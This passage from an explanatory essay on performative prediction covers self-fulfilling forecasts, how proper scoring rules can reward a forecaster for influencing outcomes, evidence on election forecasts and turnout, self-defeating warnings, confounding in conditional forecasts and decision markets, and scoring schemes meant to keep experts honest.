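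### Why a correct public forecast can exist

Suppose an economist publishes a forecast that wheat will sell for $10 a bushel. Farmers plant every field, and the glut brings the price down to $4. If she forecasts $2 instead, hardly anyone plants wheat and it sells for $9. Since $10 is too high and $2 is too low, some forecast in between, perhaps $6, must be exactly right, as long as the price responds smoothly to the forecast.

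The same argument works for probabilities. The response curve plots the resulting chance against the announced probability, both from 0% to 100%. A forecast is self-consistent wherever the curve meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve can't start below the diagonal, because no chance is less than 0%, and it can't end above it, because no chance is more than 100%. If the curve has no jumps, it has to meet the diagonal somewhere.

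Simon, and Grunberg and Modigliani, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology that extends this argument to any number of forecasts at once. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the theorem requires only that the quantities stay within fixed limits and that the response has no jumps. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social forecasting is making a correct private forecast. An economist who could correctly predict the price of wheat in private could, in principle, also find a correct price to publish.

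The proof doesn't include a method for finding the correct forecast. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster would have to know the whole response curve, including how much the farmers believe her, and that if half of them ignore her, the correct forecast is a different number. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that the result is fragile when the economy is uncertain. A statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

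Jumps in how the outcome responds to the forecast are a more basic problem. Suppose a pollster has to name the winner of an election, and enough voters will side with the underdog to defeat whichever candidate she names. Either forecast will be wrong. Giving a probability instead won't help if those voters all switch sides when the forecast crosses 50%.

Forecasters can partly get around a jump by choosing their forecasts at random. In the earlier Covid example, an outbreak is certain after a forecast of 50% or less and impossible after a higher one. Suppose a forecaster covers many cities and tosses a coin for each one to choose between announcing 50% and 51%. About half the cities then have outbreaks, so her forecasts are well calibrated when rounded to the nearest ten percentage points.

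Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always meet a chosen set of calibration tests, however abruptly people respond. She doesn't need to know the response curve, because she can learn enough by publishing forecasts and watching what happens. But she needs many similar cases, and making her error ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many. The method might therefore suit a hospital that makes thousands of predictions about patients, but it is little use for a one-off election.

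Calibration of this kind may also be useless. The forecaster with the coin gives every city nearly the same probability, so nobody learns which cities are in danger, and her coin flips determine which ones have an outbreak. Perdomo shows that forecasts can pass every calibration test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose, as an extreme case, that investors trust an analyst so completely that a start-up's chance of getting funded is always whatever she announces, which makes any forecast self-consistent. If she always says 50%, she is perfectly calibrated, but her expected Brier loss is 0.25, the largest possible for an honest forecast. Her loss would be zero if she said 0% or 100%.

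### Several correct forecasts

Several forecasts can be self-consistent mainly when people want to do what others do. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect everyone else to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite "hermits". Depositors in a shaky bank are trackers, because each wants to withdraw her money if the others will. Drivers choosing a route are hermits, because each wants the road that others avoid.

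A higher forecast makes hermits less likely to produce the outcome, so their response curve slopes downwards and can meet the diagonal only once. It makes trackers more likely to produce the outcome, so their curve slopes upwards and may meet the diagonal several times. In Palacio-Vera's model, a correct public forecast about a group of trackers may be possible even where a correct private one isn't, because they can all agree on the public forecast. The forecaster's main problem is then getting people to believe her.

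The readers of the newspaper that forecasts bank runs are trackers. Of the newspaper's three self-consistent forecasts, 10% and 90% are stable because the curve's slope is below 1 where it meets the diagonal, and 60% is unstable because the slope there is above 1. The formula that Oesterheld and colleagues give for the curve implies a slope of 0.4 at 10%. If the newspaper announces 11%, the true chance is therefore only about 10.4%, and correcting the forecast brings it closer to 10%. The slope at 90% is 0.64, so errors shrink there too. At 60% the slope is about 1.2, so announcing 61% raises the true chance to about 61.2%, and each correction moves the forecast further from 60%.

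The newspaper will have an excellent record whether its forecasts end up at 10% or 90%. A single careless forecast on the first day may determine which number they reach, and therefore whether the bank survives.

### Why a proper score stops rewarding honesty

Even when there is only one self-consistent forecast, a proper scoring rule generally won't lead the forecaster to report it. The chance that the software manager's launch is on time is 20% plus half the probability she announces, so her self-consistent forecast is 40%. Suppose the director scores her with the Brier rule and she wants to minimize her expected loss. If she reports r and the resulting chance is c, her expected loss is again the sum of the event's uncertainty, c(1 − c), and the penalty for misreporting, (r − c)².

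| Announced | Resulting chance | Uncertainty | Penalty for misreporting | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Her expected loss is always 0.2 plus a tenth of her report, so she minimizes it by announcing 0%. She knows this is false, since the launch still has a 20% chance, and announcing it halves the chance the launch would have had if she had been honest. When the event was like rain, her report couldn't change the uncertainty and could only add a penalty for inaccuracy. Now a low report makes failure more likely, which makes the launch easier to predict, and this lowers her expected loss by more than the penalty raises it. As a reader commented on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a forecaster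 gains points both by being accurate and by making the outcome more predictable.

The same commenter suggests that this could explain why people are overconfident. If confidence makes success more likely, the best-scoring forecast is more extreme than the truth. But this doesn't explain the students who missed their thesis deadlines, because their optimism made their forecasts less accurate.

A smaller influence on the outcome leads to a smaller lie. Suppose the true chance of the launch is 30% plus a fifth of the probability the manager announces. The self-consistent forecast is 37.5%, but her best report is 33.3%, which makes the true chance about 36.7%. Misreporting lowers her expected loss only from 0.2344 to 0.2333, so even a slight concern for her reputation for honesty would probably be enough to stop her.

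The newspaper's honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected loss, 0.09, so the Brier score doesn't favour the bank's survival. But if the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the formula for the curve gives a 94.6% chance of a run and an expected loss of 0.054, the lowest for any announcement. A newspaper that cared only about its score would therefore predict a certain run, which would help to cause the bank's collapse.

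### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that these examples are typical. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they can construct a response curve, even one that is never steep, whose only self-consistent forecast isn't the best-scoring report. They also find that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring report for a randomly drawn smooth response curve is almost never self-consistent unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

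A small lie shows why. If the manager announces 39% instead of 40%, the chance falls to 39.5%. The Brier score squares the error, so being half a percentage point off adds 0.000025 to the expected penalty. But the launch also becomes slightly more predictable, which reduces the expected penalty by about forty times as much. Whenever the curve slopes at all, some small lie usually improves the expected score in this way.

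With the Brier score and two outcomes, however, the gap between the best report and the true chance is at most the slope of the curve multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. If raising the announcement by ten points never moves the chance by more than one point, the slope is at most 0.1 and the best report is within five points of the true chance. When the manager's best report was 33.3%, the limit was 0.2 × 16.7, or 3.3 points, which is exactly her error. A director who knows only that a forecast has little influence can therefore trust it reasonably well.

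The director could also choose a different scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for a question with two outcomes, some proper rule can make the error as small as he likes if he knows a limit on how steep the curve is. These rules are impractical because they reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. He might have to stake millions of dollars on an accurate forecast near two-thirds but only a few cents near one-half. If there are several self-consistent forecasts, such a rule also favours the highest or the lowest, so the newspaper would still prefer one outcome for the bank.

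With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this. Some error remains, and when the forecaster's influence is small, the error grows at least in proportion to it. This limit applies to questions such as whether a product will launch on time, late or never.

In simulations with two outcomes and straight-line response curves, Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors of more than five to ten percentage points were common. The largest errors matched the theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5. At steeper slopes they were smaller, because when people's responses bring the outcome's probability close to whatever was forecast, almost any forecast is nearly correct.

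They then tried questions with five outcomes, using 948 randomly generated responses. The straight-line distance between the announced probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10, which is about the error from overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. The error depended more on where the self-consistent forecast lay than on how much influence the forecaster had. These are toy models, and nobody knows how closely real response curves resemble them.

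Prediction markets avoid much of the problem if each trader is small. The manager gains from a false forecast because her announcement changes the chance of the launch. A trader with a tiny share of the market can't move the price enough to affect the outcome, so she treats the chance as fixed and bets on what she believes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the price in such a market ends up close to a self-consistent forecast. But nobody in the market chooses which self-consistent forecast that is, so the price might settle at 90% for the bank run.

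### Paying a salary and checking the work

Another approach is to punish dishonesty directly instead of rewarding accuracy. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) considers an expert who may face an audit. The further her report is from the truth, the more likely the audit is to catch her. For example, if a financial institution misreports an important figure, investigators can demand its documents.

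Adding an audit to a proper score reduces the distortion in the forecast but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the director audits the manager whose best report was 0%, and her expected fine is half the squared distance between her report and 40%. Her best report rises to 30%. If he makes the fine ten times as large, it rises to 39%. Her best report gets closer to 40% as the fine grows but never reaches it, because the score still rewards her a little for making the launch predictable.

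If the director pays her a fixed salary instead, the fine is the only part of her income that depends on her report, so she does best by being honest. But she also has no reason to work at the forecast. Chan assumes that the expert already knows the true probability, and notes that a real scheme would have to encourage her to find it out.

The director also needs some way to tell how far a report was from the truth. He doesn't know the true probability, and a false forecast may look as plausible as an honest one. But he can look for evidence of what the manager believed, such as a bug list, an email to a colleague, or a venue booking for the launch party when she has announced 0%. An audit like this could catch a deliberate lie, but it would miss a manager who had convinced herself that the number was right.

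Chan also considers events that become less predictable after a confident forecast. If voters hear that their candidate is almost certain to win, some may stay home and make the race closer. The best-scoring report is then less extreme than the truth, so whether a forecaster gains by overstating or understating confidence depends on how people react. No single proper scoring rule produced the most honest reports in all of his simulations.

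### Do election forecasts keep voters at home?

People in American politics do worry that forecasts keep voters at home, as Chan describes. Before the 2016 presidential election, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning. She lost the election, and lost Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by less than one percentage point each. She later wondered how many people had thought the race was over.

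*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) tested whether forecasts have this effect. The researchers showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race, giving some the candidate's expected share of the vote, some the probability of winning, and some both. A candidate expected to receive 55% of the vote, for example, had an 87% chance of winning. On average, people who saw the 55% figure expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while those who saw the 87% figure expected 64.6%, a landslide. About one in eleven of those who saw only a probability gave nearly the same number as their estimate of the vote share, so they had probably confused the two.

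In a second experiment, 1,171 people played five rounds of a voting game. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams. Voting cost $1 and raised the team's chance of winning. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a vote share and a probability of winning, both of which the researchers had chosen at random.

Players voted less when the probability was further from 50%. Turnout fell by 3.4 percentage points at a distance of 20 points and by 6.9 at 40 points. The vote share had no detectable effect, but it was never more than ten points from even, which weakens the comparison. The two estimated effects per point were fairly similar, and the one for vote share was much less precise.

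Nate Silver, the election forecaster, said that the paper shouldn't have been published. He argued that its experiment found people underconfident when they saw probabilities. The statistician Gelman (2020) reviewed this argument in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* and couldn't find the evidence for it. Silver may have meant another result in the paper. People who saw that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning estimated that chance at only 69.9% on average, which is underconfident. But those who saw the equivalent vote share estimated it at 59.6%, which is further off. So seeing the probability gave people a better idea of who would win but a worse idea of the margin. The dispute is partly about which of these beliefs affects whether people vote, and the survey can't settle that.

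Oleg Urminsky, who had studied the same question with Lucy Shen, agreed that people misread probabilities but doubted that this stopped them from voting. Across four of his and Shen's studies, with 854 people in total, the type of forecast had no significant effect on whether people said they would vote. Westwood and colleagues also found no clear effect on stated intentions, but they replied that 93% of their respondents said they would vote, which left little room for a difference, and that saying so takes little effort. Urminsky also pointed out that people misread the race most when one side is far ahead, which is when a great many voters would have to stay home to change the winner.

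Field experiments on real elections have also produced conflicting results. During the 2010 elections for US state governors, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, showed voters different polls, some suggesting a close race and some a comfortable lead. The polls changed voters' beliefs about how close the race was but had no effect on turnout. A much larger experiment in 2014 also showed little connection between perceived closeness and turnout, although the researchers warn that the strength of this evidence depends on how much their messages changed people's beliefs. Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) found the opposite in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*. In earlier experiments that Westwood and colleagues cite, telephone calls about a close race raised turnout among the people who answered, but postcards had no effect,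 perhaps because few people read them.

The largest effect comes from France. Some of its overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from the mainland had come out, so their voters practically knew the result. Researchers compared elections before and after a reform ended this, and estimated that the exit polls had lowered turnout by 12 percentage points. That is strong evidence that people vote less when the result seems settled, but an exit poll is much more conclusive than a forecast of 70% or even 90%.

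Lower turnout can change the winner only if it hurts one side more. In the voting game, players on the leading team were not detectably more likely to abstain than players on the trailing one. Westwood and colleagues argue that the forecasts could still have hurt Clinton, because Democrats saw more of them. Forecasting websites had mostly left-leaning audiences, and more than 30% of Democrats in a national survey expected one candidate to win "by quite a bit". This is possible, but applying results from a game with $2 prizes to the Michigan election requires several assumptions. Gelman is sceptical of large effects from small causes but points out that a small effect could decide a very close election, and he concludes that he doesn't know.

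If the effect is as small as the field experiments suggest, the response curve for an election forecast is nearly flat, and forecasters lose little accuracy by ignoring their own influence. Forecasts may have more influence over people who react within minutes. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, the live forecast on Silver's website, FiveThirtyEight, malfunctioned and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Their odds on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and the interest rate on US government bonds rose by a few hundredths of a percentage point. Some traders may have misread the same early vote counts that distorted the forecast, so the forecast may not have caused all of these changes.

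### Warnings that avert the harm

People who forecast disasters usually hope to change the outcome. In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 Ebola cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after allowing for unreported ones. By that date the two countries had reported fewer than 20,000.

The CDC's estimate assumed that nobody would do more to stop the epidemic and that people wouldn't change their behaviour. Both assumptions turned out to be wrong, but the gap between 550,000 and 20,000 measures neither the CDC's error nor the warning's success. President Obama had announced a large American military mission to Liberia a week before the CDC published its estimate, though his officials may already have known about it. New cases in Liberia began to fall at around the same time, before most of the treatment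 centres the Americans had promised were open. Liberians had seen their neighbours die and had good reason to change how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, whatever the CDC said. Some of the gap may also be error, because a small mistake about how fast an epidemic is growing makes a forecast four months ahead badly wrong.

In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody tried to control it. A week later Britain went into lockdown. Critics have since called the 510,000 figure a failed prediction, while defenders say it described a disaster that was averted. The estimate probably influenced the government, but ministers had also seen Italy's hospitals overflow, and many people had started to stay at home before the law required it. Nobody can observe how many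 people would have died if Britain had carried on as normal, so neither side can prove its case from the death toll.

Successful warnings can look like very inaccurate forecasts. Suppose a scientist warns ten towns that each has an 80% chance of flooding, which is correct if the towns don't prepare. Each town builds a barrier that reduces its chance to 10%, and one town floods. Her 80% forecasts came true 10% of the time, and her average Brier loss is 0.58, more than twice what she would have got by saying 50% every time. Someone who looks only at this record will call her an alarmist, and the next town she warns may not build a barrier.

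A forecaster could publish the self-consistent forecast, the probability that remains correct after people react to it. Suppose towns prepare more thoroughly the more worried she sounds, so that each town's chance of a flood is 80% minus six-tenths of whatever she announces. The only self-consistent forecast is 50%. If she announces it, half the towns will flood and her calibration will be perfect. If she announces 100%, she will be wrong four times out of five, but only 20% of the towns will flood.

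This gives honest experts a difficult choice. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that this choice explains why climate scientists often sound more alarming in the media than in their papers. They fear that if their forecasts assume people will take precautions, people will relax and not take them. But a scientist who keeps exaggerating, even for a good cause, will lose the public's trust, and her response curve will then become flat. The essay's remedy is to state what each forecast assumes, so that she can give the 80% and the 10% together.

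Bad forecasters can also claim that their warnings prevented the outcome. If engineers repair a dam because someone warned that it would burst, it will probably stand whether the warning was right or wrong, so its survival is almost no evidence either way. Kopec discusses the reverse case, self-fulfilling predictions, whose success proves nothing if announcing them guarantees the result. The engineers can better judge the warning by what they find when they open up the dam. For an epidemic, it helps to compare the forecast with what happened in the first few weeks, before anyone had time to react, or in places where people did little.

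## Conditional questions and decision markets

The scientist's two flood forecasts, 80% if a town does nothing and 10% if it builds a barrier, are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. A town can react however it likes, and the forecast for the choice it makes will still be correct.

Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which predicts future temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution. A central bank that bases its inflation forecast on a single assumed interest rate also makes a conditional forecast, but readers have to guess what inflation would be at other rates.

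### When a pair of forecasts works

In the earlier Covid example, no single forecast can be correct, because any forecast above 50% makes officials impose the distancing that prevents the outbreak, and without distancing the outbreak happens. Boeken and colleagues solve this by asking for the chance of an outbreak under each option. The forecaster announces 100% without distancing and 0% with it. The officials choose distancing because its number is lower, there is no outbreak, and both forecasts are correct.

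This works because the forecast affects the outbreak only through the officials' decision, so once we know whether they imposed distancing, the forecast makes no further difference. That is no longer true if the forecast also frightens people into staying at home. The officials might then do nothing and still see no outbreak, so the 100% forecast would be wrong. The forecaster could add people's own precautions to the question, but she would have to do the same for every other way her forecast might affect the outcome.

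Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables influence which, we can't be sure a correct conditional forecast exists unless this condition holds. Without it, people might react in a way that makes any forecast wrong.

The condition also rules out a hidden cause that affects both the response and the outcome. Such causes are common, because officials usually act when they have reason to expect trouble.

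### A conditional probability is not an effect

Suppose a disease threatens 1,000 regions and is severe in 200 of them. Officials can see how severe it is in their own region before deciding whether to adopt a protective policy, but the forecaster can't.

| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Number of regions | 200 | 800 |
| Share that adopt the policy | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of serious harm without the policy | 50% | 5% |
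| Chance of serious harm with the policy | 30% | 3% |

The policy reduces harm in both kinds of region. But of the 260 regions that adopt it, 180 are severe and 80 are mild, and about 56 suffer serious harm. Of the 740 regions that don't adopt it, only 20 are severe, and about 46 suffer serious harm. The correct conditional forecasts are therefore 22% with the policy and 6% without it. An official who takes the difference as the effect of the policy will conclude that it more than triples the risk of serious harm.

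If every region adopted the policy, 8.4% would suffer serious harm, and if none did, 14% would. Someone choosing a policy for all 1,000 regions needs these numbers. Statisticians distinguish the probability of harm given that we see the policy adopted from the probability of harm if we adopt it ourselves.

A forecaster could give either pair of numbers if the question specified which. But if the director scores her on what happens in the regions that adopt the policy, she will do best by forecasting 22%, even if he asked for the policy's effect.

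Her forecast can also change these numbers without changing how well the policy works. Suppose that after she publishes it, officials adopt the policy in all the severe regions and half of the mild ones. Of these 600 regions, 72 will suffer serious harm, so the correct forecast given the policy drops from 22% to 12%. This is why Boeken and colleagues exclude hidden common causes.

### Markets that choose between options

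In a decision market, people trade on conditional forecasts, and a decision maker uses the prices to choose between actions. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such markets in 1999 and later gave the name "futarchy" to their use in government. In a typical version, people bet on what will happen if a company hires a certain candidate, and the market refunds everyone if the company doesn't hire that candidate.

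In *Conditional Markets*, the slides for a 2002 talk, Hanson shows how to get the same information from ordinary bets. One ticket pays $1 if the government moves its troops, and another pays $1 if it moves them and there is a war. If the tickets cost 20 cents and 6 cents, traders put the chance of war at 30% if the troops move. Hanson compares this with the chance of war if the troops stay where they are, and he already lists "decision selection bias" as a potential problem.

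The disease example has the same bias. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* described it in 2015 with an imaginary market on whether North Korea would attack the United States with nuclear weapons if Hillary Clinton became president. In this scenario, whether Kim Jong-Un stays in power affects both the election and the chance of an attack. Traders should therefore consider an attack more likely if Clinton wins, even if her presidency wouldn't cause one.

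The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight first wrote about the problem in 2022, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, and returned to it more forcefully in 2025, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. The later post describes a hypothetical case in which Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, uses a decision market to decide whether to fire Elon Musk. The traders think a new chief executive would be slightly better for the share price, but they have also heard a rumour that Denholm hates Musk and wants to ruin him. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true, and she may go on to damage Tesla to destroy his wealth. The traders should therefore expect a lower share price if she fires him than if she keeps him, even though they think replacing him would itself raise the price.

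Some supporters of decision markets answer that Denholm could promise in advance to follow the prices. Her private motives would then no longer affect the decision, so the decision couldn't reveal them.

### The two-coin experiment

Dynomight doesn't think such a promise solves the problem, and uses two coins to show why. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Each coin has a market. At the end, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 a share if it lands heads, and refunds everyone who bet on the other coin.

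Coin A is the better choice, but shares in B may be worth more because a refund protects their holders if B turns out to be bad. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, they will bid up its price, and anyone who already holds shares will receive $1. If they discover that it always lands tails, they will sell, the organiser will flip A, and anyone who holds shares in B will get a refund.

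Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, in which he would wait until 24 hours before the close to reveal what kind of coin B was. Traders all knew that A was more likely to land heads, but still bid B's price far above A's.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that such prices are badly biased and that basing decisions on them would be a mistake. He argues that the bias appears only when new information comes out after traders set a price and someone then uses that information to decide. In Bailey's market, the final prices were sound because the information came out before the close. If the organiser had decided the day before, the prices would have misled him.

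Dynomight had also described a version in which nobody knows when the decision will come. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser flips the leading coin immediately, and an equal chance that he reveals what B is. A share in B is then worth about 74 cents, so if the decision comes first, he flips B, the worse coin. That mistake would hardly matter when the chances of heads are 59% and 60%, but by the same arithmetic a share would be worth 62 cents if B had only a 45% chance, so the market could choose a 45% coin over a 60% one.

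Hanson's solution is to hold a separate market just before each possible decision, with the options A, B, or wait. No new information can come out between the price and the decision, so the bias disappears. This suits a board that votes on a known date, but it is much harder for a government that may have to react to an invasion at any hour.

A reader of Dynomight's essay made a different defence, using a market on cancer treatments in which one option is to cut off the patient's left leg. There is a 1% chance that tests will show this to be the best treatment. While the option is unlikely to be chosen, it makes sense for traders to overpay for its shares, because they will probably get their money back. Once it is close to being chosen, they should sell, because they might have to keep the shares. The reader concluded that the market can still choose the best option even if the prices of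 unlikely options are wrong. That seems right if traders have time to react before the decision. In Dynomight's second version they don't, because the organiser may flip the leading coin on any day.

### Hanson's remedies

Hanson's fullest answer is in *Decision Selection Bias*. The bias arises only when the decision maker uses information that isn't in the prices. He therefore recommends either letting the market decide directly or letting insiders trade, and announcing clearly when the decision is due. He considers serious bias rare and illustrates this with a board deciding whether to keep or dismiss its chief executive. Only some of the possible relationships between the two resulting share prices would lead the board to the wrong choice.

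The disease example suggests that the problem may be more common in public policy, where officials are supposed to respond to information about how bad things are. But it also shows why Hanson's first remedy works. If traders could see which regions were severe, the market for a severe region would show a 30% chance of harm with the policy and 50% without it. The market for a mild region would show 3% and 5%, so both comparisons would favour the policy.

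Inviting the officials to trade is one way to get their information into the prices, but it would let them bet on a decision they control. To avoid this, they could publish what they know instead, unless it has to stay secret.

Letting the prices decide may not remove the bias either. Critics point out that traders also have private information, which the market's choice can reveal. Suppose a company uses a market to decide whether to build an extravagant headquarters. The building would waste money, but the traders expect the market to approve it only if many of them privately know that sales are strong. Approval would then be a sign of strong sales, so traders will pay more for shares that pay out if the building is approved, and the higher price can lead to approval. Hanson could answer that the bias disappears once the final prices reflect everything the traders know. But companies use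 these markets because knowledge is scattered among their staff, and it may still be scattered when the decision is due.

His other suggestion is for the government to randomly reject 5% of the proposals it would otherwise have accepted. He prefers this to adopting proposals at random, because skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. He thinks random rejection should produce good estimates of what happens without a policy.

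A reader asked whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the random rejection, and the disease example suggests that they would. Of the 260 regions that want the policy, the government turns down 13 at random. The rate of harm is 22% in the regions that keep the policy. Adding the 13 to the 740 regions that never wanted it raises the rate without the policy only from 6.2% to 6.7%, so the policy still looks disastrous. But among the 13 alone, which are similar to the regions that kept the policy, the expected rate is 36%, which correctly shows that the policy helps the places that choose it. However, bets on random rejection would pay out in only 13 of the 1,000 regions, and the market would cancel the rest.

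The dispute isn't settled. In January 2026 Hanson added a note that the writer Scott Alexander believed he had found a solution. Dynomight still wants people to run more conditional markets, as long as they are as cautious about inferring cause and effect from the prices as they would be with observational statistics. Hanson hopes to test different designs in the laboratory, because he thinks theory can only partly account for human behaviour.

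### Why experts may lie about options nobody tries

A second difficulty remains even without hidden causes. Suppose a director will choose whichever of two projects, A and B, has the higher forecast. An expert believes that A has a 10% chance of success and B a 50% chance. The director will pay him according to the Brier score of his forecast for the project she chooses, since she will never find out how the other one would have gone.

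If the forecaster honestly reports a 50% chance of success for B and 10% for A, the director chooses B, and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.25. If he instead reports 5% for B, she chooses A, and his expected loss is 0.09 because his forecast for A is still honest. The lie cuts his expected loss by more than half and lowers the director's chance of success from 50% to 10%. She never tries B, so its outcome can't expose the lie.

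*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital where such a lie could kill people. The hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One group of patients has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the forecaster gives a single number, she scores best by forecasting exactly 70%. The patients then don't get the extra care, and 90% of them die. The hospital might instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. But deaths are easier to predict when 90% of patients die than when 20% do, so she scores best by claiming that extra care would raise the death rate above 90%.

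Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. When a decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast from a single expert, no symmetric scoring rule can make honesty the expert's best policy in every case. A symmetric rule, such as the Brier score, ignores which outcome the decision-maker wants, so a correct forecast of 10% scores as well as a correct forecast of 90%, and both score better than a correct 50%. The expert can therefore score better by steering the decision-maker toward a predictable project, even when another is more likely to succeed.

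The expert can have a reason to misreport even the chance of success for the option that the director tries. Suppose she prefers A because it is cheaper, and will choose it unless he forecasts a chance of success below 20%. If he believes the chance is 10% and says so, she chooses B and his expected loss is 0.25. If he says 20% instead, she chooses A and his expected loss is only 0.10. Boeken and colleagues prove that if forecasts can influence the choice in any way, no ordinary proper scoring rule reliably rewards honesty, even about the option that the decision-maker tries.

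Traders in a decision market have a similar temptation. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) gives an example in which a manager will hire one of two developers. The market gives a 60% chance of finishing the project on time with developer A and 80% with developer B. A trader agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the manager hires B, she cancels the market on A, and the trader earns nothing from his information about A. So he buys A's shares until they cost 70 cents and sells B's until they cost less than A's. The manager then hires A. The trader expects to profit on A's shares, and his trades in B, on which he would have expected to lose money, are cancelled.

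### Choosing at random

Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that the decision-maker can restore the expert's incentive to report honestly by giving every option some chance of being chosen. She must also divide the expert's score by the chance she gave the option that was chosen.

Suppose the director takes the project with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. She then divides the expert's Brier loss by the probability with which she took that project, either 0.9 or 0.1. The project she rarely takes counts for more when she does take it, which exactly offsets how rarely it is scored. The expert's expected loss is therefore the sum of his expected losses on the two projects, whichever one she favours. If he is honest, this is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34. If he claims that B has a 5% chance, it rises to about 0.54.

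But choosing A one time in ten to keep the expert honest lowers the director's overall chance of success from 50% to 46%. She can choose A less often, but if she chooses it only once in a thousand times, she must multiply the expert's loss by a thousand when she does. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to carrying out a terrible option whenever a random draw selects it. The scheme also requires the exact probabilities with which they choose, and they may not know them.

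### Giving the expert a share

The director can also pay the expert for the project's success. Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that every scheme that reliably leads a single expert to recommend the best option works like giving or selling him shares in the project.

For example, suppose she offers him 100 shares that each pay $1 if the chosen project succeeds. The first costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on up to $1. If he recommends B, which he thinks has a 50% chance, he buys 50 shares for $12.75 and expects to receive $25, a profit of $12.25. If he recommends A, which he thinks has a 10% chance, he buys 10 shares for 55 cents and expects to receive $1, a profit of 45 cents. So he recommends B, and the number of shares he buys reveals his probability that it will succeed.

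Such a scheme can reward the expert only for his recommendation and for an honest estimate of how much it is worth to the director. This is enough when a project can only succeed or fail, because its value then depends on a single probability. But if a project could make a fortune, break even or bankrupt her, she can't also pay him for an accurate probability of bankruptcy, because that would tempt him to recommend projects whose outcomes are easy to predict. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, an expert scored on accuracy prefers a project that is certain to fail over a good one with many possible outcomes.

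Boeken and colleagues avoid this problem when the director knows that her options differ in value by at least some minimum. She pays mostly for success and adds a bonus for accuracy that is too small to change the recommendation. Suppose she knows that one project is at least 40 percentage points more likely to succeed than the other. If she pays the expert $100 for success, she can add up to $40 for accuracy without giving him a reason to recommend the worse project.

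To pay for success, the director has to put a value on the outcome, which is easy for a company that wants profit but difficult for a hospital or a government. Hudson adds that the scheme can fail if the outcome changes what the decision-maker wants or her ability to report it. If she consults several experts, she must also stop them from betting against the project, because anyone who profits from failure has a reason to give bad advice.

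### Making experts compete

Hudson's own scheme doesn't require putting a value on outcomes. The director asks two or more experts and pays each one according to how much better his forecast is than the average of the others. If the experts steer her towards a more predictable project, they all become more accurate, so none of them gains anything.

Suppose two experts both know that A has a 10% chance and B has 50%. When they disagree about a project, the director believes the more optimistic one. If both claim that B has a 5% chance, she chooses A and both score zero. But either expert can do better by telling the truth about B, because she will believe him and choose B, and his expected loss will be about 0.2 lower than his rival's. Exaggerating doesn't work either. If an expert claims that A has a 60% chance, she chooses A, and his rival, who honestly reported 10%, has the lower expected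 loss.

Hudson proves that if the experts know the true probabilities, the director will choose the best option whenever no expert could do better by changing only their own forecast. This condition always holds when all the experts forecast honestly. In experiments in a simple simulated environment, training prediction models to compete in this way improved both their accuracy and the decisions based on their forecasts.

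The scheme's main weakness is that it assumes the experts share the same correct information. If their information differs, the director will often choose whichever project someone has most overestimated, because she believes the most optimistic expert. The experts could also agree to lie together and split the money outside the scheme. Even when the scheme works, an expert has no strict incentive to be accurate about the projects the director rejects, although a rival may be able to profit from correcting a very inaccurate forecast.

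The director could instead have one expert recommend a project and another predict how it will turn out. The first receives a share of the project's success. The second has no say in the choice and is paid by an ordinary proper scoring rule. The experts can have different information, but the director again needs to put a value on success.

### Scoring many similar cases

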